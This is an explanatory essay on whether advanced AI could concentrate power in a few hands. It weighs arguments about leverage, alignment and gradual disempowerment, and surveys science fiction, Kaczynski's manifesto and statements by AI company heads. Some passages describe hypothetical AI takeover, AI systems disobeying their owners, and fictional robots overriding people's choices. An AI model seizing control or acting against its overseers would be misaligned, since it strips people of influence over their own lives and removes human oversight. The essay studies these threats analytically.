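# Could advanced AI leave most people subordinate to those who control it?

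## What the claim says

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing, planning and research. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could take away most people's economic and political influence, perhaps within a decade, and leave them subordinate to the few people who control the AI systems, or to the systems themselves.

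The argument starts from the fact that rulers and employers need other people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Both figures come from *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Anyone who needs that many people has to keep them at least partly willing to cooperate. If machines could do the work, rulers and employers would no longer need those people and would have much less reason to heed them.

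The claim is about a concentration of power well beyond today's. Power is already very unevenly spread, and almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to the profile. But no country accounts for more than a quarter of world output, and no company's revenue equals even 1% of it (Walmart's, the largest, equals about 0.6%).

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Disempowerment is the loss of effective influence over the decisions that shape one's life and society, whatever one's formal rights or income. Leverage is what people can withhold or threaten to make rulers heed them, such as work, taxes, military service or revolt.

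### The five steps

The argument comes apart into five steps:

1. AI becomes able to do nearly all the work that people value.
2. It obeys whoever controls it.
3. Few people control it.
4. Everyone else loses leverage.
5. The loss lasts.

The first step is less remote than it may sound. As of December 2026, the best AI systems work as agents, meaning programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, do a growing part of the research there, and have settled some famous open problems in mathematics. Success in programming and mathematics doesn't show that AI can do jobs such as nursing or roofing, so "nearly all" remains a prediction. AI that matched ordinary workers at a lower price would be enough to fulfill it, so the prediction doesn't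 strictly require superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks.

If AI never gets that far, people can still sell their labour. The tasks left to humans might even become the bottleneck of the whole economy, which would make human work more valuable. 80,000 Hours accepts that this could happen but suspects it might not last. It also suspects that owners of capital could pull ahead anyway, because they could turn money directly into labour by running more AI.

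Whether AI obeys depends on alignment, the effort to make an AI system reliably pursue intended goals. In this debate, it matters whose goals those are. If AI doesn't obey its owners, they don't control it and won't keep whatever power it brings. But if people expected AI to disobey, they might also be slower to adopt it. Businesses would deploy less AI, and a would-be dictator would hesitate to use an automated army that might turn on its commander.

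The AI supply chain is already concentrated in a few companies. Stead and Hobbs report that NVIDIA chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures are weaker evidence of control by a small group than they seem, because selling a chip is different from deciding what runs on it, and the three companies with most of the computing capacity are rivals. Control could narrow much further in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and its abilities grow rapidly as a result. One company might then have sole access to AI that can do nearly all work.

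If there is no such explosion, or if laggards catch up quickly, control of strong AI could end up widely shared. Hadshar said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if AI let everyone do far more, concentrated power might not be a worry. But wide access may not be enough to prevent concentration. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that sells its systems to anyone and still captures almost all of the economic gain because of how the market works.

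The most direct objection is to the step about leverage. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by saying that humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. If that holds in practice, a handful of owners could become enormously rich while the public could still tax and restrain them. Society would be very unequal, but most people would not be subordinate in the sense meant here. Few dispute that people would keep the legal right to vote, but proponents doubt that voting would still influence a government that no longer needed its voters to work, fight or pay taxes.

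If the loss doesn't last, the claim is only that people would go through a bad, possibly terrible, period that they could later end.

### Who would rule

People who say that humanity could "lose control" may have any of three outcomes in mind. In the first, a few people rule through AI. They might seize a state in an AI-enabled coup, using AI in place of the human supporters a coup used to need, or they might grow rich enough to ignore everyone else. In the second, AI systems rule after an AI takeover, in which they seize control to pursue their own goals. In the third, nobody rules, and institutions drift away from human interests without anyone choosing it, as AI gradually replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this process in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

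Whether people or machines rule depends on whether the AI systems obey people. Suppose one company's systems run a country's army, tax office and power grid. The company's leaders rule only if the systems do what they intend; otherwise, the leaders are as powerless as everyone else. Progress on alignment therefore makes rule by machines less likely, but it also gives an ambitious person a more dependable tool. For this reason, *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), estimates the chance of rule by a tiny group only on the assumption that the alignment problem has been solved.

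Drift is harder to classify, because every AI system involved might obey its users. A ministry's AI could do what the ministry asks and a bank's AI what the bank asks, yet together such systems could produce a society that nobody can steer. 80,000 Hours points out that the same drift could stop before that point and leave a few people in power. It also sees no clear line between human and machine power, and expects many scenarios to involve some of both.

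People also use similar terms for much milder events. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses "loss of control" for a hypothetical case in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Such a case could involve a single system that does great damage but does not rule anyone.

A claim about rule by a few people needs a number for "few", or at least a test. nonplus sets the number at fewer than 25 people in control of the future. Hadshar asks whether a small number of people have the power to make all of the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs look instead at how many people lose power. They call concentration of power extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement then sustains itself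 so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The power can be economic, political, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe). A ruling class of a hundred thousand might meet this definition but not the other two.

### What it means to lose power

Bales (2024) shows in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI systems gaining power does not imply that humans lose it. The word "power" covers two things. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do, and power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. One person can gain power-to without others losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains a good deal of power-to from the resulting wealth, and the patients gain some as well. The standard argument that AI systems would seek power is about power-to, since money, energy and computing help with almost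 any goal. It takes a further argument to show that humans would lose power as a result.

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes three losses that such an argument might try to establish. Domination means that someone has illegitimate power over you. Legitimacy matters because a good basketball coach, who orders players about with their consent and for their benefit, hardly disempowers them. Incapacitation means losing the capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friends and some purpose. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

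"Humanity loses power" and "most people lose power" are different claims, and evidence for one may not support the other. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of Earth's resources and flourishing there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Nobody on Earth need be incapacitated, yet humanity has no say in most of what happens. Bales counts humanity as disenfranchised only if it has no influence, even through "the dictatorial whims of a single human". A world ruled by a human tyrant therefore does not qualify, although almost everyone in it is dominated.

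One way AI systems' gain could become human loss is through power-over. Control over people could be useful to an AI system, either to put them to work or to stop them from interfering. Bales notes that the system must be strong enough to control people, but not so strong that their labour is worthless to it and their resistance harmless. Force must also work better than trade, and among nations it often doesn't, because war harms even the winner.

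In the other route, an AI system takes land, energy and factories, which may leave people without what they need, whether or not it has any use for those people. This argument depends on the system having a goal so broad that more resources always help, but not on a middle band. Whether AI systems will have such goals is an open question. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment depend on very strong assumptions, that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative, and that the matter is unsettled.

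That verdict is about rule by machines. Bales mentions the possibility that a group of humans could use AI to seize power but sets it aside. Part of the gap is easier to fill for human rulers, because some people clearly want power over others, but one must still show that AI could give them that power.

### Rich but without a say

Disempowerment is different from poverty, though the two are easy to confuse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, puts "power centralization" and unfair distribution of benefits under one heading, and describes the harm as inequitable benefits and greater inequality. That is a real concern, but a government could address it with generous payments and leave the distribution of power unchanged.

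Hadshar described such a country to 80,000 Hours. In it, nobody has a job, but elections continue, and candidates compete to offer the best state handouts. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with help from biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so the candidates they choose suit those companies. Voters go along with this because they are getting rich. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what gets investment, and they shape what everyone else reads and believes.

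Views differ on whether anything has gone wrong in this country. Stead and Hobbs hold that AI-derived power does harm only when someone exercises it in a way that disempowers others. The oligarchs are doing that, at least politically, so the case counts as harm on their view. If the oligarchs stopped but kept the ability to overrule everyone, that ability alone would still amount to domination on a view that Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Someone who thinks political power matters only as protection against tyranny would see little to object to, provided the rulers were certain to stay kind.

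That proviso matters because someone whose income depends on a ruler's goodwill, and who has nothing to withhold, can't do much if the goodwill runs out. Hadshar observes that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve when preventing it would cost them very little. Labour differs from a handout because each person has some to sell and nobody can confiscate it. Someone could lock the worker up, as Hadshar says, but would then lose the work. Poverty and powerlessness are therefore separate conditions, though powerlessness leaves people exposed to poverty.

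### When a loss is permanent

People have lost their say before and got it back. The loss lasts only if they have little influence and no realistic way to regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) includes both conditions in its definition of permanent disempowerment. The paper is a failure-mode analysis, which here means tracing each path to disaster and working out which barriers would have to fail.

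Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to distinguish the two conditions. Let H be the influence that people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. Let Q be the probability, given some AI-driven process, that people either keep meaningful influence or recover it. The probability of permanent loss is then 1 − Q. A country under foreign occupation may have a very low H but a high Q if the occupier is overstretched and the population is armed. A comfortable society that keeps handing decisions to machines may still have a fairly high H while its Q falls, because the institutions that could take the decisions back are weakening. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that they provide no way to measure either quantity. They also leave open how influence is distributed among people, which is most of what one would want to know when assessing a claim about the few and the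 many.

Delegation alone is weak evidence of subordination, because people routinely delegate while keeping the means to change their minds. People who have not recovered their influence by some date may still recover it later. Anyone who claims the loss is permanent needs to explain what prevents them from doing so.

Proponents say AI could remove the usual threats to a ruler's power. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would be ineffective if machines did all the work and all the fighting. A single world power would face no foreign rival. Stead and Hobbs add that loyal AI systems could replace the generals, ministers and intelligence chiefs who have always been able to turn on a head of state. Death has ended many dictatorships, but a government run by AI might preserve a dictator's values indefinitely.

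All of this reasoning is about regimes that have never existed. The claim that a regime could outlive its ruler requires the most obedience from the AI systems. They would have to follow a dead ruler's intentions through every repair and replacement, with nobody left who could say what those intentions were. If they failed, the ruler's order would end, but the people living under it would not necessarily regain their influence.

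## What science fiction has said about who controls the machines

Writers imagined versions of this future long before anyone could build it. Their stories can serve as thought experiments. The writer imagines a machine, leaves much of human nature unchanged, and works out who ends up in control. In some stories the machines rule, in others nobody does, and in others a few people use machines to rule everyone else.

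### Machines displace people

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a June 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler asked what creature would succeed humans as ruler of the earth, and answered that people were building it. He applied the theory in Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to steam engines. He argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them well, so human choice does for machines what natural selection does for animals. Machines were getting better at regulating themselves, he wrote, while more people spent their lives tending them. He predicted that humans would eventually become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

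Butler expected the machines to be kind masters because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. In today's terms, that need would give people leverage. He also saw that people might lose this leverage, because it would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and people have strong reasons to build machines that can.

Butler's letter is half a joke (he looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines"), and it doesn't show that growing dependence on machines will put machines in charge. People depend on wheat without being ruled by it. Butler also treats humanity as a single party, never mentioning the employers of the men who tended machines in 1863.

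Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* considers what machines do for their owners. A traveller reaches a country that has destroyed most of its machines because a professor convinced people that machines would supplant them. A second Erewhonian writer disagrees and argues that machines are extra limbs which people keep outside their bodies. On this view, a rich man is a more highly developed organism than a poor one, and only millionaires have the full set of limbs. Butler plays this for laughs, but the idea that machines add to the power of whoever can afford them is a serious alternative to the professor's theory.

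Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". Its robots are made of artificial flesh, and Čapek later insisted that he had meant "biological machines", according to Centauri Dreams' *Robot at 100* (2021). The manager of the factory that makes them promises goods so cheap that nobody will have to work. Workers who have lost their jobs riot and smash robots, and people arm the robots against them. Governments then buy robots as soldiers. In the play's famous ending, the robots kill every human but one, but for years before that they obey people who use them to kill others.

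In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the robots revolt only after a factory scientist makes some of them more like humans. The robots can't reproduce, so the directors hope to trade the secret of making them for their own lives, but the manager's wife has burned the manuscript. If the scientist had left the robots alone, their owners might have commanded armies that never mutiny, in a world that no longer needed its workers. The play doesn't show how those owners would have ruled, because the robots kill the directors along with almost everyone else.

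### People grow helpless through dependence

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), nearly everyone lives alone in an underground room, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation. People lose the ability to live without the Machine, though it never rebels. Each specialist understands a small part of it, and eventually nobody understands the whole. When the music develops a fault, listeners complain to a committee and then get used to the noise. Later the repair apparatus itself needs repair. When the Machine stops, the people who depend on it die, although some outcasts survive on the surface.

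Forster's world has a Central Committee, but he writes that it announces changes rather than causing them. It yields to a pressure whose origin nobody knows. This is very close to gradual disempowerment. The story requires almost everyone to give up the same skills at the same time. No rival country keeps its own engineers, and no ambitious committee member notices that a population this helpless would be easy to rule.

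The machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) take charge by following their instructions. Humanoid robots arrive in a small American town and offer free service to anyone who signs over their property. A local dealer in cruder household robots loses his business within days. The humanoids exist "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and they interpret harm so broadly that they forbid driving and sharp tools, open every door themselves, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy.

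The inventor of the humanoids built them to end war. He didn't trust other people with the controls, so he made the central directive impossible to alter, and now he can't alter it either. This is a real dilemma, because preventing a tyrant from redirecting a system in this way also prevents anyone from correcting it. Williamson makes his task easier by giving the humanoids unlimited numbers and near-perfect competence, and by leaving out any owner who might profit from them. The signatures are more believable, because each householder gets free help by signing and no single signature hands over the town.

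Iain M. Banks made rule by machines attractive in his Culture novels, which he began publishing in 1987. Enormously intelligent machines called Minds run a civilisation without poverty or compulsory work. Its citizens can do almost anything they like but have little power over the Minds, and they are safe mainly because the Minds are fond of them. Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos have both named the books among their favourites.

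### Owners or managers rule the rest

In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), engineers record a skilled machinist's movements on tape, use the tape to run the machines, and dismiss the machinist. A giant computer plans the country's production, and tests determine who may become an engineer or a manager. Most other people have to choose between the army and a public works corps. They have houses and televisions, and they still vote, but the president they elect is a handsome figurehead with no say in what the machines do. The novel anticipates by decades the scenario described by Ted Kaczynski, the mail bomber, in which a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs the masses.

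The managers in Vonnegut's *Player Piano* owe their position to their jobs, which aren't safe either. One engineer invents a device that does his job and is promptly unemployed. Vonnegut never says who would be in charge if automation replaced the top managers too. The managers also still depend on one another's loyalty, a weakness that rulers with fully automated systems wouldn't have, and a senior manager becomes the figurehead of a revolt. The rebels wreck their city's machines, but some of them are cheerfully repairing a drinks machine before they have surrendered.

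In *Manna* (2003), by HowStuffWorks founder Marshall Brain, the first people to lose control of their work are fast-food workers who still have their jobs. A program called Manna dictates every small step to them through headsets, such as which bin to empty next. Other companies adopt it, and the copies begin to share records, so workers fired by one company can't get hired by another. Robots take over the physical work only later, when they can see well enough, which reverses the usual order of automation. The unemployed end up in bleak public dormitories that they can't leave.

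Brain contrasts this with a community in Australia where every member holds an equal share of the robots and of what they produce. The machines are much the same in both places, so the difference in people's lives comes from ownership. Brain mostly assumes that automation would push wages down in this way, which is a question for economic models. He also says little about why voters would accept the dormitories, or why the rich would let such an attractive rival survive. Equal ownership also doesn't settle who is in control. The Australian system connects to its members' nervous systems and can stop anyone about to commit a crime, so much depends on who can change its rules.

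### The warning in *Dune*

Frank Herbert set *Dune* (1965) tens of thousands of years in the future, in an empire without computers. Long before the story begins, humanity destroyed its thinking machines in a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad. Plough's *Maniacal Visions* interprets the name as a reference to Samuel Butler.

Early in *Dune*, the Reverend Mother Gaius Helen Mohiam tests fifteen-year-old Paul Atreides. He must keep his hand in a box that causes terrible pain while she holds a poisoned needle to his neck. Afterwards, she explains such tests by telling him that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, "but that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them."

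In *Dune*, Mohiam describes a disaster that could happen even if every machine worked exactly as its owner wished, whereas a robot revolt requires machines to disobey. Some people give up thinking for themselves and rely on machines that others own, so making the machines more obedient would help only the owners.

Mohiam's warning also differs from the usual argument about leverage, which starts with rulers who no longer need people. In her account, people first voluntarily give up the habit of judging for themselves. The word "permitted" suggests that some people already wanted to rule the others, and that the others' dependence removed what had stopped them.

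Her two-sentence account leaves a lot out. Herbert doesn't explain why the other people couldn't get machines of their own, how many enslavers there were, or how the revolt succeeded. If the masters had obedient thinking machines and everyone else had forgotten how to think, the masters should have won, but they lost after a struggle of nearly a century. *Dune* is therefore hard to cite in support of the claim that such enslavement would be permanent.

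Readers disagree about whether the revolt in *Dune* was against machines or the people who controlled them. *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* (Popular Science) describes a ruling class of technocrats that grew out of humanity's reliance on machines, and says people feared the controllers of AI more than AI itself. *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun* (McBryde, 2026) likewise calls the revolt a war on technocracy. Plough describes a war between humans and thinking machines that tried to replace them.

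The novel gives some support to both readings. Mohiam's lines are about the machines' owners. But the glossary defines the jihad as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots", and an appendix sums up its creed as "Man may not be replaced", with no mention of owners in either passage. Prequels that Herbert's son Brian wrote with Kevin J. Anderson later turned the jihad into a war against a machine overlord, which probably explains why many people remember it as a robot revolt.

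Mohiam isn't a neutral historian either. As McBryde points out, she belongs to the Bene Gesserit, a sisterhood that benefits from the order that replaced the machines. In that order, an emperor rules, noble families hold whole planets as fiefs, and the Spacing Guild monopolizes travel between the stars. The Bene Gesserit arrange marriages to breed a superhuman, and plant religious myths on distant worlds in case a sister ever needs to exploit them. Most people are born into a fixed class, and a small elite still rules them even though the revolt got rid of the machines.

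People in this empire still delegate their thinking, too. *Dune's Butlerian Jihad and the future of AI* (Villar, 2026) lists the human replacements for computers, including the Mentats, who do complex analysis for noble houses. One house captures a Mentat, Thufir Hawat, from its enemy and keeps him working by secretly poisoning him and putting the antidote in his food. Lords who depend on human minds have to worry about loyalty, which they would not have to do with an obedient machine.

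The elite has a weakness, though, because the Guild's navigators need a drug called spice to steer their ships, and spice comes from a single planet. Paul becomes emperor partly by threatening to destroy the supply for ever, which forces the Guild to give way. The planet's desert people, whose fighting made his victory possible, end up with a ruler they worship and a religious war across the galaxy.

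### How people use *Dune* in 2026

People now use Mohiam's warning to argue for quite different policies. *Who Owns the Machines?* (Duncan, 2026) opens with it. Duncan, a software engineer, thinks extinction by AI is improbable and worries more about cheap AI-powered hacking and about a handful of companies using public fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. On this view, strict controls meant to prevent a machine takeover could bring about what Mohiam describes by leaving the machines with fewer owners.

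Others want to restrict the technology itself. *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'* (Pethokoukis, 2026) collects several examples. In 2023, the journalist Michael Cuenco called for a "jihad" against AI that would unite everyone who stood to lose from the technology against those who stood to profit. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which Pethokoukis compares to the commandment in *Dune*, "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Musk praised Herbert in 2014 for advocating limits on machine intelligence, and later started building advanced AI.

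In May 2026, social media users announced that Pope Leo XIV had declared the Butlerian Jihad with his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. McBryde thinks people who use the phrase as a slogan have misread Herbert, who in his last *Dune* novel linked the jihad to "mob motivation".

By then the phrase had also become part of a criminal case. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 10 April 2026. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* that the device set a gate on fire but hurt nobody. Police arrested him at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside.

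He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on the chat platform Discord and on Instagram, according to *Fighting technology is futile*, an article in *The Spectator* (Dee, 2026). Longview Investigations, whose journalists had interviewed him in January, reports that he used the name "Butlerian Jihad" on another Discord server.

His username fits his reported motive only loosely. A document that police found on him discussed "our impending extinction", and he told Longview Investigations that AI would probably end the human race. Both statements express a fear of what machines would do to everyone, whereas Mohiam warns about some people enslaving others. A username is also poor evidence that a novel caused anything. He credited his views on AI to the arguments of safety advocates such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky condemned the attack, as did the campaign group PauseAI, in whose public Discord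 server the accused had posted 34 messages. The accused has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July.

Pethokoukis thinks *Dune* is the wrong guide and recommends Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels of the early 1950s. In these, Hari Seldon uses a mathematical science of mass behaviour to foresee the crises that will follow the fall of a galactic empire. Each crisis looks fatal, but deeper forces are already leading towards recovery, and the greater danger is that frightened people will do something rash. Pethokoukis believes the United States is in a similar position after two decades of slow growth, and that AI could restore growth if people don't panic.

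This is a reasonable argument against panic, but faster growth wouldn't determine who controls the machines. *Foundation* is also a strange choice for anyone who worries about rule by the few, because Seldon's plan works only if the public doesn't know its details, and a hidden group of experts protects it by manipulating people. The plan's mathematics also didn't allow for one person with as much power as the Mule, who can control emotions, and it nearly fails when he conquers much of the galaxy.

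### Whether stories shape opinion

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted what they found into four pairs of hopes and fears:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
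| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Whether the hope or the fear in each pair comes true depends on control of the machines. In the last pair, the hope is that AI will give someone power over other people, and the fear is that the machines will rebel. For the people subject to that power, the hope coming true would be a disaster even without a rebellion. The scheme has no separate place for their fear, which shows how easily Mohiam's warning gets lost.

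Cave and Dihal argue that such stories can affect how people develop and regulate AI, even when they are far from the real technology. Heffernan's *Orga is not Mecha* (2023) traces the idea of AI as an existential risk to fiction and argues that reading such stories literally does harm. But an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Butler's readers could have dismissed self-acting machines as satire, and they would have been wrong about the machines, whether or not his conclusion was right.

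The influence of stories is hard to measure. Pethokoukis cites a September 2026 poll in which 63% of Americans said AI could one day destroy humanity, and suggests that the *Terminator* films have shaped public views more than the friendly android of *Star Trek*. The poll can't show this, because Americans have also heard the heads of AI companies warn of disaster.

In a 2018 survey experiment on "killer robots", Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is a correlation, and people who already distrust such machines may enjoy films that confirm their view. The finding also concerns machines that kill, so it is little evidence of whether *Manna* or *Player Piano* would change anyone's mind about who should own machines.

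Engineers seem to take a more hopeful message from fiction. Omar Mubin and colleagues looked at how engineering papers mention 21 well-known fictional robots. Of 121 mentions, 60 were hopeful, 40 neutral and 21 gloomy. The friendly WALL-E came up 20 times and the killer robot of *The Terminator* twice. The researchers suspected that some engineers were avoiding the darker examples.

### What a story can show

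A story can show that something is possible, at least in the sense that its parts fit together, and that is enough to refute some confident claims. Mohiam's warning, for example, challenges the view that AI is safe for the public as long as it obeys its owners. Stories can also draw attention to mechanisms that others have neglected. Brain saw that software could take over the manager's job while people still did the physical work, and Čapek saw that governments might turn robots on the unemployed before any robot rebelled.

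No story can show that its outcome is likely, because the author decides what happens. Authors also need conflict, so a future in which institutions adapt and people keep their influence would make a dull novel, even if it is probable. Adding details can make a story more convincing, but it also makes the story less probable. In *R.U.R.*, humanity dies out because one company holds the secret of making robots, a scientist alters the robots, governments arm them, and someone burns the manuscript containing the secret. If these four events were independent and each had an even chance, all four would happen one time in sixteen.

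Counting how many authors have imagined the same future doesn't help show whether it will happen, because they read one another and their works aren't independent evidence. Frank Herbert, for example, appears to have named the revolt against thinking machines in *Dune* after Samuel Butler, who had written about intelligent machines before him.

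## What technology enthusiasts and critics have argued

Ted Kaczynski, the former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, made one of the clearest arguments that a few people could use machines to rule everyone else. He attacked people in the United States with home-made bombs for 17 years, killing three and wounding many others. In 1995 he offered to stop if a major newspaper printed his manifesto against industrial society, and *The Washington Post* did. A few paragraphs of it are about intelligent machines, and people who detest him have argued about those paragraphs ever since.

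### One passage and its readers

Kaczynski imagines machines that can do everything better than people, so that nobody needs to work. Either the machines make all their own decisions, or some people keep control of them.

In the first case, Kaczynski expects people to let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions work out better. He doesn't expect the machines to seize power or people to hand it over on purpose. Eventually, he thinks, the decisions needed to run society will be too complex for any human to make, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. Thirty years later, Kulveit and colleagues called a process like this gradual disempowerment. Kaczynski thinks nobody can guess what the machines would do in that position.

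In the second case, ordinary people may still control their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite controls the large systems. Kaczynski thought this was already true in 1995, but that the elite would gain better techniques for controlling people and would no longer need their work, which would make the masses "a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A more humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might look after them, providing food, a wholesome hobby and "treatment" for anyone dissatisfied. Kaczynski regarded even this as a disaster, because people would have become domestic animals.

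These fates differ greatly, but in all of them the elite decides and the masses have nothing to bargain with. Kaczynski's argument is weakest in its treatment of the elite. He describes it as if it were one person, and doesn't explain how it gained control of the machines or why its members wouldn't fight over them.

Ray Kurzweil, a technology enthusiast, quoted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and named Kaczynski as its author only on the next page. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) describes the book as the outline of a utopia in which people become nearly immortal by merging with robotic technology. If that happened, people wouldn't have to choose between ruling machines and obeying them, because they would be partly machine themselves. But whoever made and updated the machine parts would have more direct control over other people than the elite Kaczynski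 described.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reprinted the passage in the magazine *Wired*. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane" but saw some merit in the reasoning. He began handing friends Kurzweil's book and watching their reactions when they discovered who had written the passage. One friend, the computer designer Danny Hillis, said that the changes leading to Kurzweil's merger with machines would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Getting used to each change is also how people lose control in Kaczynski's first case.

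Joy found similar ideas in the work of Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would push the price of matter, energy and space so high that humans couldn't afford to live. Governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long time, by using taxes to support people with what robots produce. But this solution could fail if the public lost control of the government.

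Joy worried less about Kaczynski's elite, the few people who control the machines, than about technologies that almost anyone could use. He feared that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could copy themselves, and that individuals or small groups could build them without rare materials or large facilities. He concluded that scientists should give up research that is too dangerous.

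Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that Joy had overlooked society's capacity to respond. They objected to technological determinism, the belief that one can predict a society's future from its technology. In 1940, for example, the physicist R. M. Langer predicted household uranium power packs and a classless society. In 1974, nuclear experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100.

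Their best example is genetically modified food. In the late 1990s its spread seemed unstoppable, but then Europeans put up legal and political obstacles, Indian protesters attacked seed companies, and farmers uprooted crops they feared nobody would buy. One company had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, but faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize contaminated other crops.

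This is good evidence that the public can stop a technology that its makers think is inevitable. But the people who stopped it had leverage, because shoppers could refuse to buy and farmers could refuse to plant, and the companies lost money as a result. A boycott would do less harm to a company that sold mainly to other automated companies and to the state. Brown and Duguid also listed natural language processing and "strong artificial intelligence" among the technologies that are always said to be about to arrive. That was fair in 2001, but computers now handle ordinary language well, so at least one of those forecasts came true late.

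### What the heads of AI companies say

Some heads of AI companies now warn about a loss of leverage. In a 2021 blog post, *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman predicted that AI would be able to do almost any job within decades and would shift power from labour to capital (Sun, *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, 2026). He proposed heavy taxes on land and on the shares of AI companies, and wrote that most people would end up worse off if policy didn't adapt.

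If Altman's forecast is right, his remedy will be harder to enact, because the more power owners of capital have, the better they can resist taxes on it. In an April 2026 white paper, OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital gains and a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies. When Sun asked which specific legislation the company supported, a spokesperson declined to give examples. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a political group that spent over $2 million on advertisements against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wants to tax AI and pay the money directly to Americans. Bores had also introduced safety rules for AI developers, so the tax plan may not be why the group opposed him.

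On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman set out their current position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI, but with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes is right if the companies decide for themselves when to move the limits, but a moving limit can still stop a company if somebody else makes that decision.

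The "people" in control could still number only twenty. But Altman and Brockman also say they want to preserve individual agency, and argue that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Competition, however, also gives each company a reason to hurry.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and has written more about this problem than any other head of an AI company. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

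Amodei fears what authoritarian governments, above all China's, would do with advanced AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he puts AI companies in the next tier of risk and admits that this is awkward to say as the head of one. In February he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the power that had gathered in his industry "almost by accident", according to Fortune (2026). He told Axios in 2025 that democracy rests on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value", and that without this leverage things become "kind of scary". He writes in the January essay that he doesn't mean to suggest any of the dangers are certain or even likely.

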